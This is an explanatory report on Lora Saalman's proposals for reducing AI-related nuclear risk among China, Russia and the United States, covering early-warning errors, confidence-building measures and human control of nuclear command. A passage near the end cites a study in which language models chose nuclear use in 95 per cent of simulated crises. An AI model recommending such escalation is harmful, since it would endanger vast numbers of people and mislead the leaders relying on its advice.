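# Lora Saalman's proposals for reducing AI-related nuclear risk among China, Russia and the United States

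## What danger are Saalman's proposals meant to reduce?

Lora Saalman studies China's nuclear, cyber and advanced conventional weapons. She is an Associate Senior Fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that researches conflict and arms control. Her SIPRI staff profile, *Dr Lora Saalman*, lists earlier posts as director of the institute's China and Global Security Programme and vice-president of the Asia-Pacific Programme at the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank. She was the first American to earn a doctorate from the Department of International Relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where she did all her coursework in Chinese. Much of her evidence comes from Chinese-language engineering journals and military writing.

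Since 2018, Saalman has written about how artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear war more likely, above all among China, Russia and the United States. She describes how a government that doubts it would notice an attack in time turns to machines that watch and react faster than people can, and how those machines make it easier to start a war by mistake.

### Warning, retaliation and stability

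Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. As long as its rivals believe it could, they gain nothing by attacking first. Submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos help nuclear forces survive an attack. Retaliation also requires nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of an attack, support their decisions and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Countries define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report that Saalman co-wrote, point out that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and directing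 forces.

A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them after it detects the attack but before the attack lands. This posture, called launch on warning, gives leaders only minutes to decide and makes the decision depend on sensor data. US officials tend to call their own version, which requires warning from several independent sensors, "launch under attack". Su and colleagues consider that label misleading because the American missiles would launch before any incoming warhead had exploded.

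The sensors can produce a false positive, which is a warning of an attack that is not happening, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real one. The best-known false positive came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed five missiles on their way from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the supervising officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, cross-checked the data with his team but could not determine whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he knew the system's technical limits and did not think anyone would start a war with only five missiles. The warning turned out to be a satellite error. American systems had also given false warnings in 1979, when a software simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on the live warning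 display, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. Both times, missile crews went on alert before officers checked the raw sensor data and found no sign of an attack.

False negatives have no comparable history, because no nuclear-armed state has suffered a surprise nuclear attack. Planners can only imagine such an attack, based on what a rival's weapons seem able to do.

All these arrangements are supposed to preserve strategic stability, which Saalman's publications define in two ways. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays that she edited after a workshop in Beijing, Saalman (2019) adopted a definition from the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, under which states are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear or any other means. Su and colleagues (2025) define it as the absence of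 any incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A government that responds to a rival's better sensors by building more missiles may regain its confidence and so restore stability under the 2019 definition, but under the 2025 definition its incentive to build them was already a sign of instability.

### The fear of missing an attack

Saalman first set out her central argument in "Fear of false negatives: AI and China's nuclear posture", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018, and developed it in two chapters of the 2019 volume. She based it on a review of 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books. Saalman writes that American military analysts worry mostly about false alarms, while Chinese analysts worry much more that their systems would fail to identify a stealthy, fast and precise strike, let alone counter it. The Chinese analysts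 have specific American projects in mind, including spaceplanes and Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a programme for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. She finds the same misgivings in Russia.

The natural response to such a fear is to react faster. China's 2015 military strategy called for "rapid response". The 2019 version does not use the phrase, but Saalman argues that researchers still pursue the idea in the technical literature. Machines can sort warning data faster than people, and some East Asian experts also expected them to avoid human error. In remarks in the EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman Speaks at Fudan University*, she warned that China might integrate AI "prematurely and comprehensively" to avoid being caught off guard.

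But a warning system tuned to miss no attacks will raise more false alarms, and a faster one leaves an officer like Petrov less time to decide that an alarm is false. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. On one setting, the system misses 10 per cent of real attacks and gives one false alarm a year. On a more sensitive setting, it misses 1 per cent and gives ten. The sensitive setting cuts the yearly chance of a missed attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but adds nine false alarms. That is a reduction of 9 in 100,000, or 1 in 100,000 for each extra alarm. If leaders think a missed attack and a mistaken launch are equally bad, the sensitive setting is better only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 false alarms would end in a launch.

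Leaders who put the yearly chance of attack at 1 in 10 would accept far more risk, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Their threshold differs only because of what they believe about the rival, since the machine is the same, so Saalman gives as much attention to national assumptions as to hardware. The threshold also depends on people catching nearly all the false alarms, which is harder under launch on warning.

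The calculation is different for a state whose forces would survive an undetected attack, since it would lose less by missing the warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly argues that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways, and vice versa. The article presents this judgement as tentative because the technology is so new.

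What one state does to feel safer can make another feel less safe, a pattern political scientists call a security dilemma. Saalman traces one example through the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. American officials believed that Russia might use a nuclear weapon early to end a conventional war on its own terms. That belief seems to have contributed to their plan for low-yield nuclear weapons at sea. The plan was a response to Russia, but it also deepened China's sense of encirclement. Saalman suggests that China could respond with swarms of uncrewed vehicles that track the American vessels and might intercept them. Boulanin and colleagues add that a security dilemma can start before anyone has deployed anything, if a government believes that a rival's investment in AI will one day threaten its second strike.

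Fear has led to automation before. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, a semi-automated system, in case an attack killed the leadership. If someone had switched it on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff had been lost, it would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. The United States built no equivalent because it feared that a malfunction could end in catastrophe. But Perimetr was reportedly also meant to calm leaders in a crisis, since they had less reason to fire early if they were sure of retaliation.

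### Gliders, underwater vehicles and swarms

Saalman's two case studies of Chinese platforms concern weapons and vehicles more than warning systems. For the first, she reviewed over 300 Chinese articles on hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket releases the vehicle in near space, and it then glides at more than five times the speed of sound, manoeuvring as it flies. Missile defences designed for a predictable ballistic arc have little chance of stopping it. The vehicle is difficult to control because flight conditions change fast and engineers lack data on them. Chinese teams were using neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to cope with this uncertainty.

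Saalman writes that a decade earlier, Chinese articles had dealt with countermeasures to gliders. Of the hundreds she has now surveyed, only one focused explicitly on interception, and the vast majority dealt with ways to get through an enemy's missile defences. She concludes that China is moving towards a more offensive posture. Her count is good evidence of a change in research but weaker evidence of a change in posture, since a state that means only to retaliate also needs missiles that can get past defences.

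Uncertainty about the payload creates a further risk. Russia has emphasised nuclear warheads for its gliders and the United States conventional ones, while China has been ambiguous about its own glider, the DF-ZF. In a crisis, an American commander who detected a DF-ZF in flight could not know whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. Saalman thinks Chinese gliders have a strong potential for nuclear use because they are meant to defeat US missile defences, and says her conversations with Chinese generals and admirals reinforced this view.

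Her second study, based on the 904 texts, deals with uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles. China was reportedly developing extra-large underwater vehicles, and its researchers were writing about swarms for anti-submarine warfare and countering air defences. Cheap swarms could offset China's inferiority in nuclear weapons, much as decoys overwhelm a missile defence. Saalman worries that if Chinese vehicles confronted an American vessel that might be carrying nuclear weapons, a collision could escalate even if no one intended it. She also found almost no discussion in these texts of keeping a human in the loop.

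Many of the uses described in the 904 texts are more mundane, including fault diagnosis, training, simulation and sensor data processing. Saalman writes that none of these uses is necessarily destabilising, and that better reconnaissance could calm Chinese fears of a surprise first strike.

### Where AI could help

That concession points to a wider qualification of her argument, since AI might reduce both kinds of error at once, while a change of setting only trades one for the other. Cold War planners automated the processing of radar data to give leaders more time to decide, and Su and colleagues accept that AI could do the same by spotting an attack sooner. But they see data as the obstacle, because there have been very few nuclear crises from which a system could learn, and a system trained on corrupted or simulated data may fail in ways that its operators cannot trace.

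AI could also make nuclear forces harder to destroy. The 2019 volume mentions long-endurance uncrewed vehicles as a way to make a small arsenal more survivable. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weaker power that improves its nuclear forces with AI may restore mutual vulnerability and so strengthen stability. Experts disagree about how much AI helps an attacker. In a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, Alex Lewis Richter found that some Chinese experts feared drone swarms could destroy China's nuclear forces. Others doubted that drones could find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean, or break a reinforced silo.

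In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release for the 2020 report, Saalman called AI technologies "enablers" and said they were unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use. Regional tensions and misread signals would also have to contribute. The 2019 volume had made the same point, describing AI as enhancing systems that often already exist and the signalling of intent as the harder problem.

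### What China has automated

There is little public evidence that China has put AI into nuclear warning or launch, and Saalman has acknowledged this from the start. In EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (2018), an interview with *The Diplomat*, she said there were no indications that China would integrate AI directly into a nuclear platform, and called its plans for AI in nuclear command "opaque at best". She added that Chinese planners also recognise the danger of a false positive. Two years later, Boulanin and colleagues tabulated the evidence they could find. They listed a long-range radar still in development for early warning, with no account of AI's role in it, and a battlefield-management system for command that drew on the study of an American programme. The best-supported entry was the guidance of the DF-ZF. They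 called the evidence overall anecdotal.

The case that China is moving towards launch on warning has since grown stronger. US officials cite its new missile silos, and Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's Rocket Force, has said that the country can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. However, Su and colleagues write that AI "has not yet been directly associated with these efforts".

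More recent research supports part of Saalman's 2018 account and complicates the rest. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, report that the US Department of Defense now judges that China has radars and infrared satellites that would allow a counterstrike before the first warheads explode. They found Chinese military researchers using machine learning to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment. This is fast, but it can undermine a safeguard the United States relies on, which requires two physically different sources, such as a satellite and a radar, to each confirm an attack. Once software has merged the readings, an operator may be unable to tell whether the two sources agreed. An official at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command down.

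But the same Chinese literature includes studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and a 2021 article in the army's newspaper cited the 1980 and 1983 incidents as a warning against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. Like Saalman, they rely on published writings about a secret subject, and they concede that nobody can say with high confidence which checks China requires before a launch. They found little evidence that fused verdicts only advise commanders or that separate algorithms assess each type of sensor, either of which would make them more confident that China demands two independent confirmations.

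## What did she propose between 2018 and 2020?

Saalman's early proposals mostly aimed to help rivals learn what the others feared and were building, because governments publish so little about their warning and command systems. She set them out in the closing chapter of the 2019 volume, in an April 2020 article and, with four co-authors, in SIPRI's June 2020 report. All three draw on workshops SIPRI began holding in 2018, and many of the ideas in the 2019 chapter came from attendees rather than from her.

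### The Beijing workshop

On 6–7 September 2018, SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute in Beijing, held the second workshop in the series. SIPRI counted more than 35 participants from China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, including scholars, diplomats, lawyers, and military and technical specialists. Saalman led the meeting with three SIPRI colleagues. Between presentations, smaller groups worked through imagined crises in places such as the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula and looked for ways to calm them.

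The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank that sent experts to the discussion, published an account of it. Most participants agreed that incidents with autonomous systems could provoke a conflict between great powers in East Asia. They imagined uncrewed vehicles colliding, operators losing control of one, or one state stealing another's. China had already seized a US Navy underwater drone near the Philippines in December 2016 and returned it about a week later. Boulanin and colleagues observe that the incident did little harm to relations, but that seizing a crewed submarine would have done more. One American participant in SIPRI's workshops concluded that uncrewed vehicles would lead to more clashes short of war without making escalation more likely.

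The working groups drew up eleven proposals, including hotlines and a code of conduct for incidents with autonomous systems, exchanges of information on national AI research, and a declaration that people would keep control of nuclear weapons. According to the Council's account, real restrictions on military AI were probably no longer feasible, because an arms race had begun and no government wanted to give up a possible advantage, but states should still renounce the automated use of nuclear weapons, at least in a declaration.

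### A matrix and three test cases

Ten of the 13 contributors to the 2019 volume had attended the Beijing workshop, and its technical judgements date from 2018 and 2019. A Japanese expert at the workshop said that machine learning was still largely confined to observation, the first step in the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The recent Chinese research on combining sensor readings into a single assessment goes beyond that step.

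Saalman's own proposals fill only a few paragraphs of the closing chapter. She proposes that researchers build a matrix comparing East Asian countries' approaches to AI and nuclear forces. It would record each country's threat perceptions, strategic culture, geography and alliances, along with the outside powers and non-state groups that affect it. Researchers would then match those entries to the AI technologies each country is developing and the weapons it is deploying.

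Other chapters of the volume contain enough to sketch two rows. China's would begin with the fear of a disarming American strike. Its geography entry would be that Chinese submarines are easier to find because they are relatively noisy and the South China Sea is shallow. Its technology entry would list uncrewed vehicles and hypersonic gliders. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but its row would include the American promise to protect it with them. It would also include missile defences, which AI could make better at stopping North Korean missiles and which China and Russia could then see as a threat to their own ability to retaliate.

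Saalman wanted such a tool because the United States shapes its nuclear forces partly on what it learns about Chinese and Russian technology, not only on those governments' stated doctrine. An analyst who sees only the technology has to guess its purpose. The matrix would make those guesses explicit and open to challenge, though the governments might dispute the entries on what they fear. The chapter does not fill in the matrix, but the 2020 report supplies part of the technological side, with tables of what eight nuclear-armed states had reportedly done to bring AI into their nuclear forces.

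She also proposed using three weapon programmes as starting points and "decisive tests" for confidence-building measures (CBMs), steps such as notifications or hotlines that help rivals interpret a state's actions correctly. The American programme is the low-yield nuclear missiles for submarines in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The Russian one is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The Chinese one is the DF-ZF glider.

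She groups these weapons because each is partly a response to another country's weapons. The American missiles were a response to Russia, while analysts commonly see the Chinese and Russian vehicles as a way to preserve the ability to retaliate despite American missile defences and fast conventional strikes. If only two of the countries agreed to a measure, the third could therefore still have its reasons to keep building weapons.

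Each case poses a different difficulty. Some participants in Beijing worried that if Russia launched Poseidon by mistake, nobody could contact it underwater to call it off, although submarines had long posed a similar problem, according to the Russian Council's account. China could reduce the danger from the DF-ZF by stating whether the glider carries a nuclear warhead, but Saalman accepts elsewhere in the volume that ambiguity about Chinese payloads may also restrain the United States. The American case changed soon after publication, when Washington announced in early 2020 that it had deployed a low-yield warhead on submarine-launched ballistic missiles. AI has no obvious role in that weapon, so the case is more a test of whether rivals can reassure each other than of whether they can manage AI.

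Saalman's cases are well-chosen hard problems, but she does not say which CBM she would try on which weapon or what result would count as success.

### What the participants suggested

Some experts thought there was still a brief opportunity to return to arms control because machine learning was immature. Others replied that nobody had settled what to control in autonomous weapons, and that old disputes were already slowing the negotiating bodies. American experts added that earlier treaties had limited development and testing, an approach that would not work for AI because states were acquiring it too fast and inspectors could not verify compliance.

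The Japanese contributors hoped to avoid some of these problems by regulating behaviour. In his chapter, Nishida Michiru explains that a treaty limiting a weapon must cover an object that inspectors can define and recognise. Autonomous weapons don't meet this requirement if a state can change the software before an inspection and change it back afterwards. One alternative he discusses is a promise not to deploy autonomous weapons capable of a disarming strike within a set distance of a rival's mobile missile launchers. Inspectors would then have to check a vehicle's location, which is easier than checking its code, but the two sides would still have to agree on which vehicles the promise covered.

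Nishida acknowledges that other familiar measures have limits. A hotline may be useless if leaders have no time to talk, and it is unclear how a rival's autonomous system would react to advance notice of military activity. He has more hope for regular visits by rivals to each other's facilities, which require less certainty than formal verification, but concedes that they build confidence slowly while the technology is changing quickly.

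Technical experts at the workshop wanted designers to build limits into a system's architecture so that no part could exceed its level of authority. They suggested this after years of little progress on proposals for kill switches. Saalman objects that technical controls are limited by the assumptions that each country's programmers write into their algorithms, often without noticing. A component could stay within its authority and still pass on a badly biased assessment. After the first workshop, in Stockholm, she also reported a gap in the law, according to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Lora Saalman Joins SIPRI Workshop on Impact of Technologies* (2018). Some participants argued that Article 36 reviews, in which states check whether new weapons are lawful, do not cover software that supports a decision but is not itself a weapon. Much of the AI that planners might want in nuclear command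 would be software of this kind.

Participants also suggested table-top exercises and strategic dialogues between the United States and Russia and between the United States and China. One American complained that existing exercises present events in sequence, while in a real crisis several incidents and actors get mixed up at once. Experts from all three countries recognised that relations were getting worse and recommended larger forums. They chose the UN Disarmament Commission, because it is open to every member state and to new subjects, and a new group of governmental experts for technical discussion.

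Chinese participants, noting that UN agendas were already full, suggested BRICS (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes China and Russia, as forums. Americans doubted that either could get beyond bloc politics. The United States belongs to neither, so China and Russia could at best use them to prepare a shared position.

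By June 2020, Saalman and her co-authors had become less enthusiastic about the Disarmament Commission. They pointed out that it had generally failed to adopt recommendations since around 2000, except in 2017, on conventional weapons. They preferred the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can set up expert groups and draft resolutions. Those resolutions do not bind states, and governments usually fix their delegates' positions in advance.

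### Informal talks first

In an article for the East-West Center, a research institution in Honolulu, Saalman (2020) proposed that China, Russia and the United States revive dormant Track 1.5 dialogues, which mix officials and outside experts, and Track 2 dialogues, which involve only outside experts. She wanted these dialogues widened to cover AI in both conventional and nuclear forces. She thought it might be too early for an agreement on AI and nuclear risk through official talks, known as Track 1. If the dialogues covered each country's concerns, they could lay the groundwork for trilateral talks.

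She wanted a new agenda for two reasons. Existing talks were stuck in historical grievances and "ossified definitions" of weapons and deterrence. China and Russia were also no longer merely responding to the United States, which was increasingly reacting to them.

The June 2020 report assigns each track a role. Track 2 raises awareness and lets experts discuss general problems without threatening national security. Track 1.5 turns the results into policy ideas, and officials then negotiate on Track 1.

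US–China nuclear talks show how far this can work. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, draws mainly on one long-running Track 1.5 series. American experts tended to use "strategic stability" narrowly, to mean preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese applied it to all of foreign policy. Santoro writes that the two sides needed several years to build enough trust for substantive discussion, but the talks eventually attracted more senior people, including Chinese officers who dealt with nuclear weapons. Separate meetings between American and Chinese scientists produced a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms in 2008.

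Informal talks can also reveal a warning that a government has not made clear in public. Boulanin and colleagues recall that a Chinese military expert told a Track 1.5 meeting in 2015 that China would consider it an act of war if Japan intercepted a Chinese ballistic missile on behalf of the United States. An American planner would want to know that before a crisis, even though the speaker could not commit his government.

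Moving from such exchanges to agreed measures has been much harder. Santoro writes that for a long time the two sides mostly stated positions and seldom, if ever, discussed practical steps. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015), a report on the ninth round of the same series, was subtitled "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue", but Saalman was still asking for groundwork five years later.

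In March 2020, just before her article appeared, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ended the US–China Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue, whose list of topics had included AI. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* attributes the decision to falling Chinese participation and to the Trump administration's frustration that China would not join official three-way arms control talks with Russia. The dispute over trilateral talks had thus helped to end the kind of informal dialogue that Saalman hoped would lead to them.

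McKeon and Melamed report in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that Beijing repeatedly rejected trilateral arms control because its arsenal differed so much from the American and Russian ones in size and composition, and that its foreign ministry restated this objection in July 2020. The objection is stronger against limits on numbers of weapons than against talks on how each country guards against false alarms, since that danger does not depend on having equal arsenals. Saalman's version of trilateral talks might therefore have been easier for China to accept than the one Washington was pressing for.

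Informal contact continued even when US–China relations were at what Shingler (2020), in *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue Convenes for the 28th Year*, describes as an all-time low. Scholars and former officials from all three countries met online with Japanese and South Korean colleagues at the Dialogue in July 2020. A forum for trying Saalman's wider agenda therefore already existed, but her sequence lacks an explanation of why governments would act on what the experts brought back.

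### The 2020 report's recommendations

The June report that Saalman co-wrote with Boulanin and colleagues compares measures by how easily states could adopt them, including steps that don't require talks. A government can act quickly on its own, but it can also reverse course, and its rivals may not follow. A treaty carries more authority, but it may take decades to negotiate and end up with only the little that everyone accepts. The report presents confidence-building measures as a useful compromise, since states could agree on them more easily and need not make them legally binding.

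A state could follow some of their technical advice without cooperation from other states. They advise states to keep early-warning systems separate from launch-command systems, with people as the only link. States should also cross-check results from different types of sensor and different algorithms. If the algorithms use machine learning, engineers should train them on different data, so that the same flaw is less likely to affect them all. States should keep machine learning out of nuclear command until they have reliable ways to test it.

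The report emphasises openness more than an ordinary arms control agenda might, because AI is hard to observe. An outside observer cannot tell whether an air defence system runs on human-written rules or machine-learned patterns. The report therefore recommends that states publish their military AI policies and general information about their research, and name a single point of contact for foreign officials. It also recommends that nuclear-armed states explain how AI fits into their nuclear modernisation plans and warn others of exercises or seabed surveys that could look threatening. Some countries have more to lose from such openness than others. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to the 2019 volume, describes China's deterrent as resting on an attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed, which gives China a reason to disclose less than the United States does.

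Two older proposals would reduce the danger whatever happens with AI. Saalman and her co-authors wanted every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and wanted Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert so that leaders have more time to judge a warning. Some Russian and American workshop participants disagreed about no first use, and Saalman and her co-authors considered both steps unrealistic in 2020. They saw more common interest in joint research on testing AI for safety, and suggested that AI could help inspectors verify arms control agreements. They also mentioned friend-or-foe identification for underwater vehicles, which might prevent some of the collisions imagined in Beijing, but thought states were less likely to cooperate on that.

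Most workshop participants thought a new treaty was premature, and they largely agreed that general limits on developing military AI were neither feasible nor desirable. But all the participants were uncomfortable with fully automating nuclear command, which they thought was morally wrong and would greatly increase the risk of accidental escalation. The authors thought states might agree to prohibit it under international law, because such a narrow ban would leave them free to use AI elsewhere in their forces.

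However, inspectors would have to read the code of a rival's nuclear command system to check compliance, and the authors thought no nuclear-armed state was likely to allow that. They suggested that the ban might have to go without a verification protocol, like the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which would leave each government to trust that the others were complying.

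## What does keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions require?

Governments that have taken a position largely agree that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But before a president makes that decision, people or machines have to detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real and draw up a list of responses. In an October 2025 report, Fei Su, Saalman, Wilfred Wan and Vladislav Chernavskikh argue that states have not said which of these earlier steps humans must also control.

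In 2020, Saalman and a different group of co-authors found that workshop participants were uncomfortable with fully automating nuclear command. The 2025 report focuses more on cases in which people keep their posts but software does more of the work.

### The steps before the decision

Su and colleagues describe three uses of AI in NC3: warning of an attack, choosing and tracking targets, and supporting decisions by analysing information and recommending actions. Official documents show that many people take part in this work. In the United States, military commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the Secretary of Defense approves the nuclear plans. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, but an executive council gives it information, and a cabinet committee reviews the targeting strategy and the procedures for each stage of alert. Russia's doctrine, revised in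 November 2024, requires someone to judge whether a conventional attack poses a critical threat.

The usual terms do not settle which of these steps a machine may take over. A system with a "human in the loop" normally waits for a person's approval, while one with a "human on the loop" acts unless a supervisor stops it. Much of this vocabulary comes from talks on lethal autonomous weapons that began in 2014. A UN report in 2024 summarised what many states think an operator needs, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the power to limit its tasks, change its objectives and switch it off. These requirements suit a drone operator better than a president who has a few minutes to decide and depends on other people's summaries.

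Under the Soviet Perimetr system, the duty officer in the bunker would still have decided whether to launch. Perimetr could therefore have complied with a rule requiring human control of only that final decision, but a rule that also covered the steps before it might have prohibited the system.

### How a false alarm could get through

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Su and colleagues worry that, over time, operators may mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement.

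People could approve every step of a nuclear response, and a president could give the order, even though only software had assessed whether an attack was happening. In one hypothetical case, a satellite picks up a flash of reflected sunlight. Software combines it with an unclear radar track and reports a missile attack with high confidence. The warning officer sees this conclusion but not the separate readings, and confirms it. The commander treats the officer's confirmation as a second opinion and asks another program to rank the possible responses. The president has five minutes to decide and picks the first option on the list.

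To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the officer, the commander and the president would each catch 99 out of 100 false alarms if they examined the evidence independently. Only 1 false alarm in a million would get past all three. If the commander and the president instead accept whatever the officer passes on, 1 in 100 gets through, even though all three have approved it. In the earlier example of a warning system, the more sensitive setting was worth having only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 false alarms ended in a launch. Three independent checks would meet that condition, but the officer's check alone would let through 1,000 times that limit. Real checks are seldom fully independent, because everyone relies on much of the same data.

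Software that recommends responses adds a further danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. A simulation without real consequences is weak evidence of what a government would do, but the finding matters more if a similar model writes the list of options for a frightened leader. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information and worsen blind spots in their thinking.

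People may resist automation bias for several reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that users tend to trust a technology too much when it is new, and may later trust it less than it deserves. Armed forces want their systems to work and can train operators to question them, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Saalman reports that Russian and American participants at the 2018 Beijing workshop warned that automation bias could lead to rash action, but also thought faster processing would give people more time to check a warning.

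### What governments have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest commitment in a joint working paper they submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise covers warning and advice because it includes "informing", but each government can decide which actions are "critical". The three also endorsed procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, which is more directly relevant to automation bias.

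The US government sets a stricter standard of human control for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for the same critical actions, while its general rules for autonomous weapons require only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Efforts to win wider support for the 2022 wording have had mixed results. The United States included it in a February 2023 draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but had removed it by the time other countries could sign in November. Three of Saalman's co-authors, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), discuss the removal in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, which they wrote without her. They report that consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much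 more discussion". The wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the second summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

Two months later, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and stressed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such commitment China and the United States had made together, but it was narrower than the 2022 promise. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing in October 2025 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out that the Lima statement is not legally binding and does not cover the use of AI elsewhere in NC3. They consider it unrealistic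 to expect the two countries to agree on limits there while relations are so poor.

China and the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Blueprint make up five of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. This matches SIPRI (2025), which found that just over half of them had explicitly said they would keep human control over decisions on nuclear use.

Russia has been more resistant to definitions. In the talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that discussing "meaningful" control or "forms and degrees of human involvement" was inappropriate. Those talks concern conventional weapons. On nuclear decisions, Su and colleagues cite research that finds broad support among Russian experts for keeping people at the centre. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical".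 His reason was that the technology needed more study, so his objection could disappear as the technology improves.

India has largely avoided the subject in its official documents. Retired Indian officers have called for human oversight and argued against letting AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously, but they do not speak for the government. Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. It has also proposed rules for autonomous weapons in general, including limits on their operation and a national body to investigate misuse. Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

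### Little clarification in 2026

Governments did little in 2026 to settle what human control means. The NPT review conference ended without an agreed outcome, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). In July, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and scientists, adopted a declaration in Rome on AI and nuclear war, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). The declaration appealed to governments but did not commit them to anything. In September, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the human-in-the-loop principle was necessary but insufficient, and that there were still no agreed definitions or means of holding states to account.

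American forces continued to adopt AI. In March the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large streams of data (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The statement does not show that AI issues warnings or recommends nuclear strikes. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but is also using it in cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications.

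Saalman's February 2026 report, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, extends her earlier work on China and the United States by comparing them with India.

### Principles, tests and a shutdown mechanism

Su and colleagues want states to write principles specifically for nuclear uses of AI. These could cover responsible development, thorough testing and regular review, and states could restore the sentence that the United States removed from its 2023 declaration. Su and colleagues would include American allies that rely on US nuclear protection, since Washington might consult them before using nuclear weapons. They also want governments to discuss what human control means for particular functions, separately from the talks on autonomous weapons. For the imagined false alarm, such a discussion could lead to a rule that the warning officer must see the satellite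 and radar readings separately.

The authors accept that principles need enforceable standards to back them. Because nuclear systems are secret, each government would do most of the work on these standards at home and with its contractors. The authors suggest borrowing from the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on the makers of riskier civilian systems. A regulator could do the same for classified systems, testing software that identifies missile launches more strictly than software that schedules maintenance.

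Testing would reveal more about false alarms than about missed attacks. Engineers can use years of peacetime data to measure how often a warning system mistakes something harmless for a missile. They can measure how often it misses a nuclear attack only by simulating one, and a real enemy would try to do something the simulation had left out. A government that mainly fears missing an attack would therefore find test results less reassuring than one that mainly fears false alarms. Tests would also have to include the operators, because a very accurate program can still be dangerous if nobody questions its rare mistakes.

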